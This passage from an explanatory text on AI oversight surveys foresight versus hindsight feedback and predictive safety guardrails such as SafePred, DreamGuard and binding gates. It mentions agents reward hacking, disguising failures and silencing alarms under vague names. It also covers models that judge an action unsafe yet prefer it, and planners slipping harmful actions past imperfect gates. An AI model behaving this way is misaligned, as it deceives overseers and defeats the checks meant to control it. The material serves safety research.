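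Scoring only the outcome leaves an agent free to take shortcuts, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out. For example, the agent might run a required search, then ignore the results and guess. But scoring each step accurately takes expertise and careful labelling, and each extra part of a reward gives the model something else to exploit, according to another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

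*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to resist users who lead up to a harmful request over several messages. It rewards only the final reply, because the early messages are harmless and easy to answer, and scoring every reply would mostly reward the model for answering the easy messages. This seems reasonable when the judge can read the whole final reply and tell whether it helps with the harmful request.

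Developers can also combine the two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Reward-SQL, which uses both step scores and a pass-or-fail score for the result to train models to write database queries. This makes sense when developers can run the query on a copy of the database and the model can't alter the expected answer.

### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

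Foresight limits an AI to actions whose value the overseer can appreciate in advance. Hindsight also allows good plans the overseer would not have foreseen, but it rewards failures that look like successes. Suppose an overseer using foresight rejects every unfamiliar plan, while one using hindsight rewards every plan whose results look good. If a plan that works is worth 10 and a disguised failure is worth −200, hindsight does better only when fewer than about 4.8% of the apparent successes are disguised failures. That share may rise during training, as it did in the cold store.

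Rewarding observed results therefore suits tasks where the results arrive quickly, mistakes are reversible and the AI can't influence the evidence. Product advice qualifies if an independent source confirms the products' features. Programming qualifies if the tests are good and the agent can neither see nor change them. Rewarding observed results is especially useful when people can recognise a good result but can't tell in advance which method will produce it.

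Foresight suits actions that the overseer understands and that could do irreversible harm or affect the evidence. Examples include deleting backups, changing who can access an account and switching off a monitor. In the mailing-group case, neither foresight nor hindsight would help a judge who never learned about the outsider.

Many jobs need both. An agent developing a drug could receive hindsight feedback from trials run by an independent laboratory, while an overseer approves each experiment in advance. A programming agent could try many fixes in an isolated copy of the system and learn from the test results, then ask for approval before it changes the version people use. Neither arrangement would be enough for an unfamiliar plan with irreversible effects, because the overseer can't foresee the results and can't safely wait for them.

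Foresight also depends partly on past results. Christiano has acknowledged that overseers often approve an action because similar actions worked before, even if they don't know why. If earlier agents silenced alarms under a vague name such as "panel reset", an overseer who saw only normal panels afterwards would learn to approve panel resets. Developers can reduce this risk by training overseers on cases where someone independently checked the outcome, for example by opening the cooling unit.

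## Does predicting consequences before judging them close the gap?

An overseer who approves an action in advance has to forecast what it will do and decide whether that would be good. Developers can give these two jobs to separate systems. In this *two-stage design*, a *world model* predicts the environment state that will follow an action, and a value model or a written safety rule then scores the predicted state. If o is what the world model observes, a the action and s′ a possible next state, the score is

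Σ P(s′ | o, a) V(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states, P is the world model's probability for each one and V is its value. A simpler version adds up the probabilities of all the states that break a safety rule and blocks the action if the total exceeds a limit.

The main attraction of predicting consequences before judging them is that people can check and correct the prediction and the judgment separately. They can compare a predicted state with what happened without agreeing on whether the outcome was good, and developers can train the world model on records of actions and results that nobody has rated. If a judge returns only a score of −3, people can't tell whether the score reflects a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster.

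### Which errors the design can reduce

A judge can err because it lacks information, predicts the wrong consequences or values them wrongly. The two-stage design mainly targets wrong predictions. In the mailing-group example, the judge estimated that 0.1% of such groups contained an outsider, but the true share was 5%. A world model trained on the results of past messages could learn the true share, and the judge would then decide against sending the deck.

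But it would also refuse for the 95 groups in 100 that have no outsider. If a safe send is worth 1 and a leak −100, sending to all 100 groups is worth −405, refusing every time is worth 0, and sending only to the 95 safe groups is worth 95. To send only to the safe groups, the judge needs the membership lists, and a world model doesn't provide them unless it can look them up.

Wrong valuation also remains a problem when the rule only limits the probability of harm, because the limit depends on how bad the harm is judged to be. With the values above, sending is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Someone who values a leak at −50 would set the limit at about 2% and approve sending at a 1.5% risk.

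The design also adds a new source of error, because the value model receives the predicted state as another description. The world model may correctly predict that all 40 members will receive the deck, but that prediction still contains nothing that would lead the value model to rate the action badly. The simulated control panel in the cold store had the same weakness. A more detailed prediction might not help if the two models' ontologies don't match.

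### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a much stricter version with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, including what is uncertain
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which produces a certificate, open to outside checking, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

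The guarantee can be either a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

This caution changes what happens when a fact is missing. Without the membership list, a cautious world model has to include the possibility that the group has an outsider. The verifier then can't prove that the deck will stay inside the company, so the agent doesn't send it, whereas an ordinary judge might have approved the send. Somebody can resolve the refusal by supplying the list, but until then the agent also refuses to send the deck to groups that have no outsiders.

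The strongest argument for the approach is that tests cover only the situations somebody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also discuss a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. This suggests less than one failure per million miles, but the estimate stops applying if other drivers become more aggressive around these cars.

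AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4%. The comparison supports the value of theory, but a bridge has to withstand a fairly short list of forces, whereas an AI that acts among people can affect almost anything.

The main objection to the proposal is that the proof is only about the world model, which may be incomplete. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The true risk could then be about 1%, and a better proof would not reduce it. A convincing world model of a company's mail system seems achievable, but it is much harder to see how anybody would build one for a new drug or a change in economic policy.

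The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. This may reduce the damage from one bad definition, but it doesn't help if all the specifications leave out the same harm.

### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has also proposed a system called *Scientist AI*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as *non-agentic*, meaning that it wouldn't pursue goals in the world. Given a question and its context, it would estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Developers could use it as a guardrail by asking how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

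A judge without goals has no motive to approve a harmful plan or mislead its users. The proposal also aims for a system that can understand agents that deceive people or tamper with rewards, and predict their actions, without becoming one itself. Predictions can influence the world too, for example by swaying an election, so a second copy of the system could check each answer and withhold it if it would have unacceptable effects.

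One objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. They can ask it how to achieve a goal, follow its answer, tell it what happened and ask again. The paper acknowledges that bad actors might do this for military or economic purposes. Ordinary companies would also be tempted, because agents are useful.

Having no goals also doesn't guarantee honest answers. Friedl and colleagues extend their impossibility theorems to Scientist AI, because its developers still have to train it to answer questions whose answers they can't check. If nobody ever detects a certain kind of harm, the predictor can't learn from records of past events how often it occurs.

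A limit on each action may also permit too much harm in total. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 63%. The predictor would therefore have to evaluate whole jobs as well as single steps, which requires longer forecasts.

In 2025, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. The guardrails that researchers tested on agents in 2026 are much more modest than either proposal. They combine a learned world model with safety rules or risk scores, and the evidence for them comes from tests rather than proofs.

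### SafePred

An agent setting up a programming project may find that the code needs a different version of Python. If it changes the version for the whole computer, the code runs, but other programs that depend on the old version break. A guardrail that checks only the immediate effect would probably approve the change.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a guardrail for such cases. It works in five steps:

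1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules and adds a general rule against drifting away from the task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. Another language model, which serves as the world model, reads the screen's contents, the task, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task.
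4. The world model lists the rules that the action would break, and a formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within the limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulations unreliable when the environment changes or an attacker interferes, so the world model doesn't simulate later steps one by one. They tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on 100 OS-Harm tasks and on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions on websites. The table compares SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that doesn't predict future states.

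| Result | No guardrail | HarmonyGuard | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm: followed the rules | 87.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm: completed the task | 22.0% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP: followed the rules | 54.8% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| WASP: completed the task | 63.1% | 76.2% | 97.6% |

A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, so these results depend on another judge that may miss harm.

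They are also weak evidence about long-term risks, which were the reason for building SafePred. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved such risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, but that seems to be the figure for all 100. Subtracting the 24 completed short-term tasks from the total of 35 leaves 11 of the 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail. Most of the improvement therefore came from tasks with immediate risks, such as planted instructions.

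### DreamGuard

SafePred's world model writes a prediction and checks it against the rules. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a prediction can leave out the evidence of danger if the model wasn't trained to preserve it. Their world model is a small network that represents the agent's history as a list of numbers and predicts how that list will change after the next action. They first trained it to predict what the agent would observe, then used labelled examples of harm to make its predictions more useful for detecting risk.

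From each predicted state, the network calculates the risk that the action is immediately harmful, h, and the risk that the run is building up to something harmful. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file. DreamGuard tracks the build-up risk with a long-running average, m, and an average over recent steps, r, and combines all three numbers:

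S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂m)(1 − w₃r)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each number counts. DreamGuard blocks the action if h reaches one limit, puts it on hold if S reaches another, and otherwise allows it.

To set the limit for S, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest value of S in each of a set of safe runs. With 99 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, for instance, they would use the 95th-lowest of these values as the limit. About 5% of new safe runs would then raise an alarm, if they resemble the old ones.

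DreamGuard's limits were set on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and kept the same for three others. On SafetyDrift, it caught 96% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 4% of safe ones. On the other three, it caught 74% to 77% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

Prediction mainly reduced false alarms in a comparison that isolates its effect. On ASSE-Security, one of the other three benchmarks, the guardrail caught 77% of harmful runs when it scored the predicted state and 76% when it scored the current one. But scoring the current state raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%.

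DreamGuard keeps information that would be lost by describing its predictions in words. But people can't read its predicted states, so they lose much of the ability to check predictions and values separately.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred and got much worse results than its developers had reported. SafePred caught between 15% and 38% of harmful runs. On two of the four benchmarks, it flagged a larger share of safe runs than of harmful ones. The test may have been unfavourable to SafePred, because it counted alarms on recorded runs, while SafePred is meant to help a working agent find a safer action. Even so, the high scores from the original tests may not carry over to other settings.

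### Advice or a binding check?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three settings for using predictions. In the first, the agent had no world model. In the second, it could ask a world model for a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate blocked proposed actions whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent then had to propose something else. By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

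The table shows results on digital office tasks, scored from 0 to 100. The safety score measures whether the agent stayed within its limits on tools, files and information.

| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: binding check | Completion: no prediction | Completion: binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
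| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Binding checks improved safety for all four models, though two of them completed noticeably less of their work. The checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as running the agent without predictions.

In simulated household tasks, binding checks used about 3.2 times as many tokens, and only Gemini clearly benefited. It completed 33% of its runs with confirmed safety, up from 20%. GLM's rate fell from 28% to 21%, and the other two models' rates changed little.

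Small differences in these results may not be caused by the advice. GPT-5.6-Terra safely completed 27.5% of household runs without advice and 22.0% with it available, but it never requested a prediction, so the drop must have come from chance or from the presence of the option. Qwen's lower safety score with advice on the digital tasks is more convincing, because the score also fell when Zhao and colleagues used two other world models.

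Advice may have failed partly because agents treated it as permission. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it. The world model predicted zero risk, the agent filed the report, and the evaluation recorded a violation of an access rule.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs, asking whether a later step would break a rule. The models often missed more risks when forecasting beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite missed risks because most steps are harmless. If 5% of steps are risky, a model that always predicts safety is right 95% of the time and misses every risk. Some of the additional misses may be unavoidable, since the forecaster also has to guess which actions the agent will choose next.

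### Why a corrupted prediction can still improve safety

To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues corrupted them in five ways. Four of these removed or damaged the explanation the agent received, or replaced it with irrelevant text. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score was 88.6, higher than with the normal binding check, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

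The predictions may still have been useful, because in all four cases the gate received the world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky and could block the same kinds of action as before. The agent lost only the explanation, which could have helped it find another way to finish the job. The explanation mattered more for Gemini, whose safety and completion scores both fell in the three such cases that Zhao and colleagues describe.

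The fifth corruption reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. As with Heath's best agent, the high safety scores probably reflect how little the agents got done.

Such guardrails therefore seem to work largely by stopping actions rather than by helping the agent recognize danger. Some of the measured safety may come from blocking actions in general, not from predicting their consequences. A gate that blocks the same number of actions at random would be a useful comparison, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one.

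In contrast to the test with corrupted predictions, another test used each action's actual result, obtained by carrying out the action in an isolated copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores stayed about the same as with the normal predictions. For those two models, errors in predicting the next step can't explain most of the remaining violations. The safety checks may have missed some harms, and others may have depended on what the agent did later.

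### A model that knows better and acts anyway

A developer might hope to avoid needing a separate gate by training the agent to recognise unsafe actions. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's safety judgement controls what it does. They gave three open-weight models workplace scenarios in which an action was possible but against the rules. They asked each model whether to allow the action, and separately measured which action it preferred to take next.

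In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. A Mistral model did the same in 35 scenarios, and a Gemma model did so in all 60.

The models still had the relevant information when choosing what to do. A probe trained on activations from the judgement task could tell safe from unsafe actions during the choice, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. The researchers then altered the activations to push the judgement strongly towards "block". This changed the model's preference for the unsafe action only 1% to 4% as much as an alteration designed to change that preference. The second alteration had the advantage of being designed for the effect being measured, but the difference is still very large.

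By contrast, adding an explicit "block" instruction to the prompt strongly changed which action the models preferred. An outside warning can therefore influence an agent even when its own judgement barely does. The experiment measured the likelihood the models assigned to different actions, not what they did over a long job, and larger models may behave differently. It still supports letting a separate gate stop an action, as in the binding checks.

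### When a planner exploits the world model's errors

When an agent is prompted for a new proposal every time the gate refuses one, it has repeated chances to get a harmful action through. If the check misses 5% of harmful proposals and its mistakes are independent, at least one of ten harmful proposals will pass about 40% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still on, but the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

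The agent in that run wasn't looking for weaknesses in the world model. A planner that compares many plans using a world model can find such weaknesses without any intention to deceive, because it favours plans with unusually good predicted results, including plans the model overrates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this problem, which researchers call *model exploitation*. It is most likely where the model has little data. A world model may be accurate on the actions people usually take, but the planner can choose actions that nobody has tried.

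Suppose the planner in the cold store compares a familiar repair with an untested one. The world model correctly gives the familiar repair a 60% chance of success but gives the untested one 95%, when its true chance is 20%. The planner therefore picks the untested repair. Testing the model on past repairs wouldn't have revealed the error, because none of them used that method.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each prediction. The penalty does little if the model is wrongly confident about the untested repair. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. They also point out that a model's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for the plans a planner selects.

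Better predictions don't help if the rule for judging them omits a hazard. For example, a planner that judges repairs only by the food's temperature could choose one that keeps the food cold but leaks a toxic refrigerant, even if the world model predicts the leak correctly.

Direct evidence for model exploitation comes mostly from controlled experiments. Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace an error from a prediction to its consequences, so it is hard to say how often exploitation causes harm in practice.

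The guardrail can also create errors for later planners to exploit. Suppose an agent proposes deleting the backups, and the guardrail substitutes a harmless action. If the log pairs the proposed deletion with the harmless result, a world model trained on that log will learn that deleting backups is safe. To prevent this, the log has to record the action the system actually carried out.
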